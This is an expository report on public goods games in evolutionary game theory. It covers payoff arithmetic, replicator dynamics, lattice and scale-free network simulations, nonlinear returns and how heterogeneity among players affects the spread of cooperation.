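# Heterogeneity, group size and the evolution of cooperation in public goods games

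## How the public goods game works and how strategies spread

A public goods game models a group whose members can each contribute to something they all share. *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games* (Funk and Hauert, 2019) gives drinking water, clean air and the climate as examples, along with the substances that microbes secrete to reach food or resist antibiotics. In each case, those who contribute nothing still get the benefit, so they end up better off than those who contribute, but if everyone stops contributing there is nothing left to share.

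Evolutionary game theory studies this problem without assuming that players reason about it. The field began in 1973 with a paper on animal conflict by John Maynard Smith and George Price. Its models contain a population of players with simple strategies, and strategies that earn more become more common. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe a genetic and a cultural interpretation of this process. In the genetic interpretation, players inherit their strategies, and successful players leave more offspring. In the cultural interpretation, players imitate whoever is doing well, which requires them to see who is better off but not to understand why.

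In the simplest models, all players are alike. Real groups mix rich and poor members, and people with one commitment and people with twenty. This report is about whether such differences make cooperation easier or harder, and a precise answer requires a few tools.

### Payoffs in one group

Take a group of G players. Each cooperator pays one unit into a pool and each defector pays nothing. The pool then grows by a multiplication factor r, which stands for whatever makes a joint effort worth more than its parts, and all G members receive equal shares of the result. If n members of the group cooperate, the payoffs are:

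- cooperator: rn/G − 1
- defector: rn/G

Here n counts every cooperator in the group, including the player whose payoff is being calculated. Some works, such as *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), describe the same game but count only the other cooperators, so the cooperator's formula has n + 1 in place of n.

Suppose G = 5, r = 3 and three of the five players contribute one unit each. The pool of 3 units grows to 9 and splits into five shares of 1.8. Each defector keeps 1.8, while each cooperator has 0.8 left after subtracting the unit they contributed. If all five had contributed, the pool would have grown to 15 and everyone would have come away with 2, more than even the defectors got in the mixed group. If nobody had contributed, everyone would have had 0.

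If one of the three cooperators stops contributing, the pool falls to 2 units and each share to 1.2, so that player ends up with 1.2 instead of 0.8. If a defector in the original group starts contributing, their payoff falls from 1.8 to 1.4. Contributing therefore lowers a player's payoff by 0.4, whatever the rest of the group does. In general, the loss is 1 − r/G, because a contributor gives up one unit and gets back r/G, which is 0.6 here. The ratio r/G is the normalised factor.

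The group as a whole gains r − 1 units for every unit that someone pays, which is 2 in the example. So there is a dilemma whenever r lies between 1 and G. If r is below 1, the group loses money on every contribution. If r is above G, contributors get back more than they put in, so paying is in everyone's own interest.

Within a group, a defector always earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator, however large r is. A player who switches from contributing to not contributing gains only 1 − r/G, because their own share of the pool shrinks too. Which of these two differences drives the spread of strategies depends on whom players compare themselves with.

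The normalised factor r/G also makes groups of different sizes comparable. With r = 3, two players have no dilemma (r/G = 1.5), five have a moderate one (0.6), and thirty have a severe one (0.1). Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) therefore compare their results by r/G rather than r in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*.

### Two players: the Prisoner's Dilemma

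With G = 2 the public goods game becomes the best-known game in the field. Setting r = 1.5 gives these payoffs to the player in the left-hand column:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Defect | 0.75 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 0.25 more by defecting. Yet two defectors get 0 each, while two cooperators would get 0.5 each. This makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which exploiting a cooperator is best, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited (0.75 > 0.5 > 0 > −0.25). Any r between 1 and 2 produces the same ranking. The public goods game thus extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to larger groups, so one would naturally expect lessons from the two-player game to carry over.

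### A large, well-mixed population

In a population with no structure, called a well-mixed population, groups form at random, so everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. When such a population is very large, the change in its fraction of cooperators, x, is usually modelled with the replicator equation. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, describe it as still the field's most widely used equation after half a century.

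The idea is that a strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Write u for the average payoff of cooperators and v for that of defectors. The population average is then xu + (1 − x)v, and the fraction of cooperators changes at the rate

dx/dt = x[u − xu − (1 − x)v] = x(1 − x)(u − v).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone plays the same way, since imitation then changes nothing. Otherwise it is positive, so the sign of u − v determines whether x rises or falls.

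Consider the other G − 1 members of a player's group. On average (G − 1)x of them cooperate, and because chance picks them, this holds for cooperators and defectors alike. A defector therefore earns v = r(G − 1)x/G on average. A cooperator earns the same amount, plus r/G from their own contribution, minus the 1 it cost. Most of the terms cancel, leaving u − v = r/G − 1 and

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 − r/G).

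Cooperators decline from any starting point until they are gone if r is below G, and spread until everyone cooperates if r is above G.

With the earlier values, G = 5 and r = 3, the rate is −0.4x(1 − x), and a population that starts with 90% cooperators has 10% after about 11 units of time. The average payoff is (r − 1)x, so it falls steadily from 1.8 to 0.2 over that time, even though players keep copying those who are better off. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) used the same two values in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, a study of punishment. Defectors won when everyone had to take part and could only cooperate or defect.

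Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, express this threshold as a rule under which a cooperator must create a total benefit of more than G times the cost. This rule applies when every contribution adds the same amount to the pool. If contributions reinforce or weaken one another, universal defection stops being stable at one threshold and universal cooperation becomes stable at another.

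The population also has to be much larger than the group. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, study the case where the whole population forms one group. Players imitate each other and occasionally switch at random, with no bias towards either strategy. Foster and colleagues prove that, under two standard rules of imitation, cooperators make up at most half the population in the long run, even when r exceeds G and every player would gain by paying. This is because defectors always earn 1 unit more than cooperators in the same group, whatever the value of r, which is the first of the two gaps above.

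In a large population, players are usually compared with players from other groups. A cooperator's contribution then raises the share in their own group without helping the defector they are compared with. Repeating the averaging for a population of Z players gives a threshold of r = G(Z − 1)/(Z − G). For groups of five in a population of 100, that is about 5.2, close to the simple answer. As Z shrinks towards G, the threshold grows without limit.

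### Copying neighbours on a network

Most real populations are not well mixed. In a network model, each player occupies a node, plays with their neighbours, and copies only them. The standard starting point is a square lattice, where everyone has four neighbours. Each player forms a group of size G = 5 with their four neighbours and also belongs to the groups centred on those neighbours. A player's total payoff is therefore the sum of their payoffs from five overlapping groups.

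*Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual simulation. Cooperators and defectors start in equal numbers, scattered at random. The computer picks a player and one of that player's neighbours, works out both total payoffs, and gives one player a chance to copy the other's strategy. A round repeats this step enough times to give every player one turn on average, and the simulation runs for at least ten thousand rounds, sometimes a million. The grids have between 200 and 1,600 players along each side, because on a small grid one strategy can die out by chance.

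The rule by which a player decides whether to copy is the update rule. On lattices it is nearly always the Fermi rule. If a player's own payoff is a and the neighbour's is b, the player copies the neighbour with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(a − b)/K]).

K is the noise. Suppose the neighbour is 1 unit better off. With K = 0.1 the player is practically certain to copy them, with K = 0.5 the probability is 88%, and with K = 10 it is 52%, hardly better than a coin toss. The rule also allows mistakes: with K = 0.5, a player copies a neighbour who is 1 unit worse off 12% of the time. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute such moves to errors of judgement or to unpredictable variation in payoffs. (Some papers write GK where others write K. With G = 5, a noise of 0.1 in one is then the same as 0.5 in the other.)

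The formula comes from statistical physics, where K is a temperature. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used it to cover everything from random drift to strict imitation of the better-off by varying a single parameter. When K is very large, the probability is close to 1/2 plus a small term proportional to the payoff difference. This limit, known as weak selection, is not very realistic, but it allows exact results where otherwise only simulations would be possible.

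In lattice simulations, everyone defects at low r, everyone cooperates at high r, and the two strategies coexist in between. There are therefore two thresholds instead of the single one at r = G. The survival threshold is the lowest r at which some cooperators persist, and the dominance threshold is the lowest r at which defectors die out. For the square lattice with G = 5 and an intermediate level of noise, *Statistical physics of human cooperation* gives a survival threshold of 3.74 and a dominance threshold of 5.49.

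So structure helps cooperators survive well below r = 5, because they form clusters and more of their contributions go to other cooperators. This is called network reciprocity. But the same structure also lets some defectors survive above r = 5, where they would die out in a well-mixed population. "Promoting cooperation" can therefore mean lowering the r at which cooperators begin to survive, lowering the r at which defectors die out, or raising the share of cooperators in between, and a change that does one of these need not do the others.

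Both thresholds depend on the noise, K. Javarone and Battiston (2016), in *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, ran the game on a lattice of 10,000 players for many values of r and K. As K rose, the thresholds moved closer together, meeting at r = 5 when K was about 10. Above that level of noise, coexistence disappeared and the lattice behaved much like a well-mixed population. With extreme noise, either strategy could take over, almost regardless of r. But coexistence returned when only about 3% of players had low noise (K = 0.5) and the rest decided at random.

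Imitation raises another problem when players differ, because someone who copies a rich neighbour may be copying a strategy that works only in the neighbour's circumstances. Foster and colleagues argue that unequal populations are better suited to rules by which players consider their own prospects, for example by comparing their payoff with what they would have earned from the other strategy. Under such rules, cooperators can exceed the limit of one half. Most of the lattice and network models still use imitation, so their results apply to players who imitate.

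### How players can differ

Players all have equivalent positions on a lattice, but their positions can differ in other networks. A player's degree is the number of neighbours they have, and a hub is a player with very many. In a scale-free network, the number of players with degree k follows a power law, falling off as k to some negative power. If that power is −3, players with ten times as many neighbours are a thousand times rarer, which still leaves a few enormous hubs in a large network. Perc and colleagues report that most real networks have highly skewed degree distributions, usually power laws. Clustering is the tendency of a player's neighbours to be neighbours of each other. It is zero on the square lattice, while on a triangular lattice, where everyone has six neighbours, two fifths of the pairs of neighbours around any player are linked.

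Lasting differences between players, or heterogeneity, can enter a public goods game in four places:

- The share of the good. Some players always draw more from the pool than others, whether they pay or not.
- The number of groups. If every player forms a group with all their neighbours, someone with k neighbours plays in k + 1 groups.
- The contribution. Cooperators may pay different amounts, because some have more to give or because they have to spread a fixed sum over several groups.
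- The size of the group. The same r then means a mild dilemma in a small group and a severe one in a large group.

These differences often occur together. A hub in a scale-free network belongs to many groups, and the group centred on it is large. How much a cooperating hub contributes to each group depends on how the modeller sets contributions. If cooperation does better on such a network than on a lattice, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which difference is responsible.

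The amount of heterogeneity matters as well as the kind. Perc (2011), in *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?*, compares two distributions of unequal shares. He treats a uniform distribution, which spreads players evenly between a lower and an upper limit, as moderate heterogeneity. He treats an exponential distribution, which puts most players somewhat below the average and a few far above it, as strong heterogeneity. If a uniform distribution runs from zero to twice the average, half the players are below average and nobody gets more than double the average. In an exponential distribution that starts at zero, about 63% are below average and about 5% get more than three times the average. Strong heterogeneity in this sense means that a few players can get far more than the rest, and a power law distribution is stronger still.

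In two-player games on networks, strong heterogeneity often helps cooperation. Populations in which a few players have exceptionally many connections or high payoffs can sustain cooperation under conditions where populations of equals lose it. Perc asks whether strong heterogeneity also helps cooperation in groups.

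## How group games on a network differ from pairwise games

A short computation shows that pairwise interactions can generate the payoffs of the smallest possible public goods game, in which three microbes share a substance that some of them secrete and the benefit is proportional to the number of producers. Perc and colleagues use this example but say that an explicit computation shows the opposite. Writers on the public goods game often say that pairwise games cannot reproduce it.

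### The linear game is a sum of pairwise games

Suppose that each of three players plays a two-player game with each of the other two and adds up the results. The player in the left-hand column gets:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | R = r/3 + S | S = (r/3 − 1)/2 |
| Defect | T = r/3 | P = 0 |

A player can face two, one or no cooperators, which leaves six totals to check:

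| Cooperators among the other two | Cooperator's total | Defector's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2R = r − 1 | 2T = 2r/3 |
| 1 | R + S = 2r/3 − 1 | T + P = r/3 |
| 0 | 2S = r/3 − 1 | 2P = 0 |

All six are the payoffs of the public goods game with G = 3. For example, when r = 2, a cooperator who faces one cooperator and one defector gains 1/2 in the game with the cooperator and loses 1/6 in the game with the defector. The total is 1/3, the same as its payoff in the group game.

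The group game can be reduced to pairwise games because a contribution has the same effect whatever the others do. Every other member gains r/G, and the contributor loses 1 − r/G. If we spread that loss evenly over the G − 1 partners, each pair plays a donation game, in which a cooperator loses c and the partner gains b. Here b = r/G and c = (1 − r/G)/(G − 1). With G = 5 and r = 3, a cooperator gives 0.6 to each of four partners and loses 0.1 for each. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, derive the same reduction for groups of any size. They also show that it requires payoffs to change in equal steps with each additional cooperator.

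The group game is a sum of pairwise games, but these differ from the two-player public goods game with the same r. The donation game with b = 0.6 and c = 0.1 is a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas the public goods game with r = 3 and only two players poses no dilemma. Cutting the group to two while keeping r the same therefore changes the game.

Perc and colleagues also suggest that an experimenter could tell whether pair or group interactions govern a microbial colony by measuring benefits and costs. This is impossible if the benefit is linear, because both kinds of interaction then give the same numbers. *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) also warns that a match with pairwise payoffs does not show that the interactions took place in pairs.

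Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, defines a "higher-order interaction" as a coupling of three or more elements that does not break down into pairwise contributions, yet describes public goods games as higher-order "by construction". The linear game does not meet that definition, because its payoffs do break down into pairwise contributions.

### On a lattice, most of the influence comes from non-neighbours

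In a well-mixed population, then, the linear group game is equivalent to a set of donation games. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, state this equivalence but caution that in structured populations some members of a group may be unable to interact in pairs. The square lattice is one example.

Each of a player's five groups on the lattice contains four other people, so a player has 20 encounters with others per round. They are distributed like this:

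| Position of the other player | Number of such players | Groups shared with each | Encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Diagonal neighbour | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Two steps straight ahead | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A player and a nearest neighbour meet in two groups, one centred on each of them. Diagonal neighbours are not linked, but they have two neighbours in common and meet in the groups centred on those two. Players two steps apart in a straight line meet only in the group centred on the player between them.

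Let a, d and s be the numbers of cooperators among the nearest neighbours, the diagonal neighbours and the players two steps ahead. A defector's total payoff is then

(r/5)(2a + 2d + s),

and a cooperator gets r − 5 on top, because they pay five units and recover r/5 from each of five pools. If everyone cooperates and r = 3, this gives 12 − 2 = 10, or 2 from each group.

Twelve of the 20 encounters are therefore with players who are not neighbours. Players still copy only their four neighbours, so the network that affects a player's payoff differs from the network of players they can copy. In an ordinary pairwise game on the lattice, the two networks are the same.

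On a network, linear group games and pairwise games differ in who interacts with whom and how much each interaction counts. *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity* (2018) cites earlier work showing that even a simple population structure can greatly complicate breaking up a multiplayer game. On the square lattice, the only complications are eight additional partners and unequal weights. A simulation of donation games with the twelve partners in the table, weighted 2, 2 and 1, would give every player the same payoff as the group game in every configuration, and so would evolve in the same way. Perc and colleagues write that group interactions are more than the sum of the corresponding pairwise interactions, but for the linear game this is true only if the pairs are limited to neighbours.

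### What noise does in pairs and in groups

Perc and colleagues are referring to work by Szolnoki and colleagues, who asked whether the shape of the network matters as much in group games as in pairwise ones. They simulated the game on square, honeycomb and triangular lattices, and on random networks in which everyone has four neighbours. In one version, players played two-player games with their neighbours, and in the other they played in full groups of four on the honeycomb lattice, five on the square lattice and seven on the triangular lattice.

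In the pairwise version on the square lattice, cooperators survived most easily at an intermediate level of noise. The survival threshold rose towards r = G, its value in a well-mixed population, both as the noise K approached zero and when it was very high. The honeycomb lattice and the random networks showed the same optimum. The triangular lattice had no such optimum, and the threshold kept falling as the noise fell.

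Clustering sets the triangular lattice apart, since the lattice consists of overlapping triangles of neighbours. Earlier work on the Prisoner's Dilemma had found the same division between networks with and without overlapping triangles.

In the group version the division disappeared. On every network, the less noise there was, the lower the r at which cooperators could survive. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute this to indirect links, since players who share a group affect each other's payoffs even if the network does not connect them. The count of shared groups supports this. The players to the north and to the east of any player have no link between them, but they meet in two groups, just as often as two linked neighbours do. If we draw a line between any two players who affect each other's payoffs, the square lattice is full of triangles. (Very large groups, which a later section covers,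 connect players over much longer distances.)

The comparison therefore changes both the size of the group and the set of partners. The difference in how the games respond to noise comes from the partners, because the linear game breaks down into pairs, and donation games with the same twelve partners would respond in exactly the same way.

Szolnoki and colleagues also found that, on the square lattice, some cooperators survived at a lower r/G in groups of five than in pairs, at every level of noise. Defectors died out only at a slightly higher r/G in the larger groups, so cooperators and defectors coexisted over a range that was wider at both ends.

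### A threshold for regular networks

Most of the results use a different update rule, called death-birth updating. A random player dies, and the neighbours compete for the vacant place, each with a chance proportional to their fitness. Fitness is a fixed baseline plus a small term for payoff. This small effect of payoff is called weak selection, and it allows exact comparisons. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator, placed at random in a population of N players where everyone else defects, has a better chance of eventually taking over than the 1/N it would have if payoffs had no effect.

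For donation games between neighbours there is a well-known rule: the ratio b/c must exceed k, the number of neighbours. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, trace it to a 2006 paper by Ohtsuki, Hauert, Lieberman and Nowak. The method behind it, pair approximation, assumes an infinite population without triangles in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Besides the fraction of cooperators x, it tracks the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. Under weak selection this probability quickly settles at

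(k − 2)x/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

When each player has k = 4 neighbours and 10% of the population cooperates, cooperators make up 40% of a cooperator's neighbours but only about 7% of a defector's. Network reciprocity works through this difference. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) later rigorously proved the rule for all sufficiently large networks with k neighbours per player, including those with triangles.

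The corresponding rule for groups comes from Li, Wu and Wang (2014), in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each alone*. They let every player form a group with all k neighbours, so that G = k + 1, and found that selection favours cooperation if

r > (k + 1)²/(k + 3).

For k = 4 the threshold is 25/7, or about 3.57, compared with 5 in a well-mixed population. Li and colleagues checked the formula with a million simulation runs per setting on random networks of 400 players, and the results agreed well. For players on a ring (k = 2), the formula gives 9/5, the same as an earlier exact calculation.

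We can compare the two rules in two ways. We can rewrite the pairwise rule, b/c > k, for the two-player public goods game, where it becomes r/G > k/(k + 1). We can also calculate how much a cooperator must give to others, in total, for each unit of their own net loss. In donation games this ratio is b/c. In the group game a cooperator gives others kr in total and loses k + 1 − r, so the ratio at the threshold is k(k + 1)/2.

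| Neighbours (k) | Lowest r in groups | Lowest r/G, groups | Lowest r/G, pairs | Benefit to others per unit of net loss, groups | Same, pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.57 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 5.44 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 21 | 6 |
| 10 | 9.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 55 | 10 |

Cooperation is easier in groups than in pairs when the games are compared at the same r/G, but much harder when they are compared at the same benefit to others per unit of the cooperator's loss. At a given r/G, a contributor loses 1 − r/G in either game, but benefits one other person in a pair and G − 1 others in a group. The group game is therefore more productive, and it would be surprising if that gave cooperators no advantage.

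Groups do badly on the other measure because much of the benefit a cooperator creates for others goes to its rivals. With k = 4 and no triangles, 12 of the 20 shares it creates for others go to players two steps away. These are exactly the players it competes with under death-birth updating, because the neighbours of a vacant place compete to fill it and lie two steps from one another.

A similar problem affects a broader claim for group games. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024) derived the weak-selection threshold for any network and applied it to all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. In the public goods game, about 99% favoured cooperation at some r of 30 or less under each of three update rules. In the donation game, fewer than half ever favoured cooperation under death-birth updating, and none did under the other two rules. Wang and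 Su call this a fundamental advantage of public goods games and attribute it to the r/G that contributors get back from their own contribution.

No group in these networks has more than eight members, so once r exceeds 8, contributors always get back more than they put in and there is no dilemma. The range up to the cut-off of 30 includes many such values of r. A donation game in which giving always lowers the giver's own payoff has no equivalent of r > G. Wang and Su acknowledge that cases where r > G may not be social dilemmas, but point out that imitation can still prevent cooperation, as it does when everyone is in one group.

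On large regular networks, the supposed advantage disappears if selection is weak and players compare themselves with one random neighbour, as in the commonly used Fermi rule. Structure then makes no difference in linear games, as *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) finds for a public goods game with several stages. The threshold in groups is therefore r = G, while in donation games no ratio of b to c is high enough for selection to favour cooperation. At r = G the net cost of contributing is zero, so in both games selection favours cooperation only if it costs nothing. This fits the lattice simulations of Javarone and Battiston, in which both thresholds met at r = 5 once the noise was high.

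With death-birth updating and weak selection, clustering lowers the threshold for groups but does not affect it for pairs, which is the opposite of its role in the noise study. On a square lattice where diagonal neighbours count as neighbours, so that k = 8 and three sevenths of the pairs of a player's neighbours are linked to each other, Wang and Su report a threshold of about 5.79, compared with 7.36 from the formula for networks without triangles. They explain that triangles matter only when players both share groups with and compete against people two steps away. If players instead compare themselves with a neighbour, clustering has only a slight effect.

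In group games, the direction in which the survival threshold moves as noise falls no longer depends on the lattice. The level of the threshold can still depend on it, and in the weak-selection limit clustering matters for group games under a rule where it does not matter for pairwise games. Perc and colleagues' inference from the noise study that differences between lattices no longer matter in group games is therefore too strong.

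### When returns are not linear

In the games described so far, each contribution adds the same amount to the pool. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, argue that this is rare in nature. For example, the effect of an enzyme usually levels off as its concentration rises. They know of no linear public good in biology outside artificial experiments.

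Let B(n) be the amount that every member receives when n members contribute, with B(0) = 0 and a cost of 1 for each contributor. If j of the other members contribute, a player who joins them gains

B(j + 1) − B(j) − 1.

In the linear game this is always r/G − 1. A common alternative makes each contribution worth ω times the one before:

B(n) = (r/G)(1 + ω + ω² + … + ωⁿ⁻¹) = (r/G)(1 − ωⁿ)/(1 − ω).

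Each additional contribution adds less value than the last if ω is below 1 (discounting) and more if ω is above 1 (synergy). As ω approaches 1, the model reduces to the linear game, including its two-player matrix.

No sum of pairwise games can reproduce the payoffs for any other ω. In a group of three, a defector gets 0, r/3 or (r/3)(1 + ω) when none, one or two of the others contribute. In a sum of pairwise games, each contributor would add the same amount to the defector's payoff, but here the first adds r/3 and the second adds ωr/3. Payoffs therefore depend on which players meet in the same group, and the number of groups they share is not enough to calculate them. Battiston, Cencetti and colleagues (2020) point out in *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* that a list of linked pairs does not contain this information, which is one reason for using the hypergraphs in a later section.

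In a large well-mixed population, each of the G − 1 other members multiplies the value of a player's contribution by ω with probability x and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Averaging over all groups gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(r/G)(1 − x + ωx)^(G−1) − 1].

The expression in square brackets is zero at

x* = [1 − (G/r)^(1/(G−1))]/(1 − ω),

provided that this lies between 0 and 1.

The first case is discounting, with G = 5, r = 6 and ω = 0.8. A lone contributor gets back 6/5 = 1.2 for a contribution of 1, so cooperators spread when they are rare. When the other four already contribute, a fifth contribution returns only 0.49, so defectors do better. The population settles at about 22% cooperators from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors. In the linear game, everyone would cooperate because r exceeds G.

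With synergy (G = 5, r = 3 and ω = 1.5), a lone contributor gets back 0.6, a loss, but someone who joins four contributors gets back about 3.04. Cooperators therefore die out if they start below 27% of the population and take over if they start above it. In the linear game with the same G and r, they die out from every starting point.

Archetti and Scheuring credit a 1991 paper by Motro with the general result. If each contribution adds less than the one before, and the first is worth more to the contributor than it costs while the last is worth less, a mixture of cooperators and defectors is stable. If each adds more than the one before, and the first is worth less than it costs while the last is worth more, there is a tipping point in the share of cooperators, above which cooperation spreads and below which it declines.

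The rule that r must exceed G also fails. Hauert and McAvoy study a multiplication factor that rises or falls in equal steps with the number of contributors. Suppose the factor in a group of eight rises from 3 with one contributor to 7 with eight. Universal cooperation is then stable, even though the factor is always below 8. Seven contributors produce a pool of 45 and eight produce 56, so the eighth raises everyone's share by 11/8, which is more than the 1 unit contributed. The tipping point here is at 62.5% cooperators. If the factor instead falls from 9 to 1, about 6% of the population cooperates in the long run.

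Defectors still earn exactly 1 more than cooperators within every mixed group, whatever the shape of B. But cooperators can earn more on average across the population, because their own contributions mean they are more often in groups with a large pool. Hauert and McAvoy describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference found in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

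Some two-player games have a stable mixture or a tipping point, so finding one of these is not enough to identify a group game. In the snowdrift game, the best choice is the opposite of the other player's, so cooperators and defectors coexist. In the stag hunt, the best choice is the same as the other player's, which creates a tipping point. But in a well-mixed two-player game, the advantage of cooperating is a straight-line function of x and can cross zero only once, so the game can have a stable mixture or a tipping point, but not both.

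Group games can have both if they require a minimum number of contributors. Suppose that everyone receives rn/G when at least M members contribute and nothing otherwise, with contributions lost if the group falls short. For G = 5 and r = 3 the outcomes in a large well-mixed population are:

| Minimum number of contributors (M) | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 2 or 3 | Cooperators die out from any mixed start |
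| 4 | Below about 64% cooperators die out; above it they settle at about 93% |
| 5 | Below about 76% cooperators die out; above it everyone cooperates |

With M = 4, a player who joins exactly three other contributors raises their payoff from 0 to 3 × 4/5 − 1 = 1.4. If fewer than three others contribute, the player's contribution is lost, and if all four others contribute, adding a fifth contribution lowers the player's payoff by 0.4. Contributing is therefore advantageous only when a player's contribution is likely to be the decisive fourth, which happens when cooperators are common but not universal. A higher threshold can help cooperation because it makes more contributions decisive, although cooperators then need a larger share of the population to get started.

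On a lattice, the requirement also affects how cooperators arrange themselves. Perc and colleagues describe simulations with groups of 25 and r/G = 0.6. When two contributors were enough, cooperators had little to gain from clustering, and a moderate number of them survived among a majority of defectors. With a minimum of 17, contributions were wasted wherever cooperators were sparse, and those cooperators lost to defectors. In a few places cooperators were dense enough to meet the minimum, and they spread from there until they held nearly the whole lattice.

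Local interaction does not always add to the benefits of synergy. Li and colleagues applied their weak-selection analysis to the discounting and synergy game. On a ring, the threshold for r is 1.99 with discounting (ω = 0.9), 1.80 in the linear game and 1.63 with synergy (ω = 1.1), so synergy helps cooperation. On networks with more neighbours and weak synergy (ω = 1.05), the threshold first rises with the number of neighbours and then falls, so an intermediate number is the worst for cooperation. Cooperators benefit from clustering when they have few neighbours, and from the extremely high value of later contributions when they have very many. In between, neither effect is strong enough to compensate for the weakness of the other.

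Curved returns also separate two thresholds that coincide in the linear game: the r above which a single cooperator has a better than neutral chance of taking over, and the r above which a single defector has a worse than neutral chance. Li and colleagues found that discounting makes it easier for cooperators to invade than to resist invasion, while weak synergy has the reverse effect. Work on curved returns in structured populations is still at an early stage. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) notes that most studies have looked either at pairwise games on networks or at groups of a single size.

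## Why heterogeneity helps cooperation in pairwise games

The argument that heterogeneity helps cooperation began in 2005, when Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that cooperators in pairwise games did far better on scale-free networks than on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) extended the comparison to three kinds of two-player game.

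In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, two cooperators each get 1 and two defectors each get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T is above 1 and S is below 0, a snowdrift game if T is above 1 and S is above 0, and a stag hunt if T is below 1 and S is below 0.

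The two-player public goods game, rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1, has S = 1 − T. With r = 1.5, for example, T is 1.5 and S is −0.5. Many network studies use a "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma with S = 0, where a cooperator who meets a defector neither gains nor loses. This game is easier on cooperators than any two-player public goods game with the same temptation T.

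Santos and colleagues simulated 10,000 players with four neighbours on average. Their scale-free networks came from the Barabási–Albert model, in which players join one at a time and prefer to link to those who already have many neighbours. Early arrivals become hubs. In a network of this size, half the players have only two neighbours, while about six have 100 or more. For comparison, the simulations also included:

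- a population in which everyone plays everyone else
- random networks with modest differences in degree
- scale-free networks with shuffled links, which leave each player's degree unchanged but remove any pattern in who is linked to whom

Every combination of T and S had 100 runs, each starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. When everyone played everyone, cooperators died out throughout the Prisoner's Dilemma. Modest differences in degree let some survive, and on the shuffled scale-free networks they survived over a wider range of T and S. In the snowdrift game, cooperators dominated the shuffled networks at every temptation up to 2, and defectors disappeared from the original Barabási–Albert networks.

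### How a hub spreads cooperation

In these simulations a player's success is the sum of their payoffs from all games, so players with more neighbours can earn more. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5, a hub with 100 neighbours, half of them cooperators, earns 50 if it cooperates and 75 if it defects. A player with two neighbours can earn at most 3.

A player picks a random neighbour and may copy that neighbour's strategy if the neighbour has earned more. The probability of copying is the difference in their payoffs divided by the product of T and the larger of their two degrees. That product is 150 here, so a player with two neighbours who picks the hub copies it about a third of the time if the hub cooperates and about half the time if it defects. Hubs spread whatever strategy they have, but at first a defecting hub spreads its strategy faster.

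But a defecting hub depends on cooperating neighbours for its payoff, and its neighbours are becoming defectors. Once only ten of them still cooperate, it earns 15. A cooperating hub's neighbours become cooperators, and the hub earns 90 when 90 of them cooperate. If these two hubs are neighbours and the defecting hub compares its payoff with the other's, it switches to cooperation with probability (90 − 15)/150, or one half. The players around it then start cooperating too.

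*Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) shows this in a simulation with T = 1.5. The last defecting hub kept defecting for about 16,000 rounds. When a cooperating hub converted it, its followers switched too, and the share of cooperators rose quickly to a new stable level.

Links between hubs matter partly because they let cooperating hubs support one another and convert the remaining defecting ones. In the Barabási–Albert model, the early arrivals, which tend to become hubs, also tend to be neighbours of each other. Shuffling the links removes many of these connections. Santos and colleagues found that after shuffling, cooperators and defectors coexisted in the stag hunt under conditions where cooperators had eliminated defectors before.

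### Cooperators have to win the hubs first

Scale-free networks protect cooperation much better against a high temptation than against a negative sucker's payoff, which Santos and colleagues describe as a strong deterrent to cooperation. If S is −0.5 instead of 0, each defecting neighbour reduces the same hub's payoff from cooperating by half a unit. With 50 cooperators and 50 defectors around it, the hub earns only 25 by cooperating, against 75 by defecting. If fewer than a third of its neighbours cooperate, a cooperating hub's payoff is negative, and it can lose more than a player with two neighbours could.

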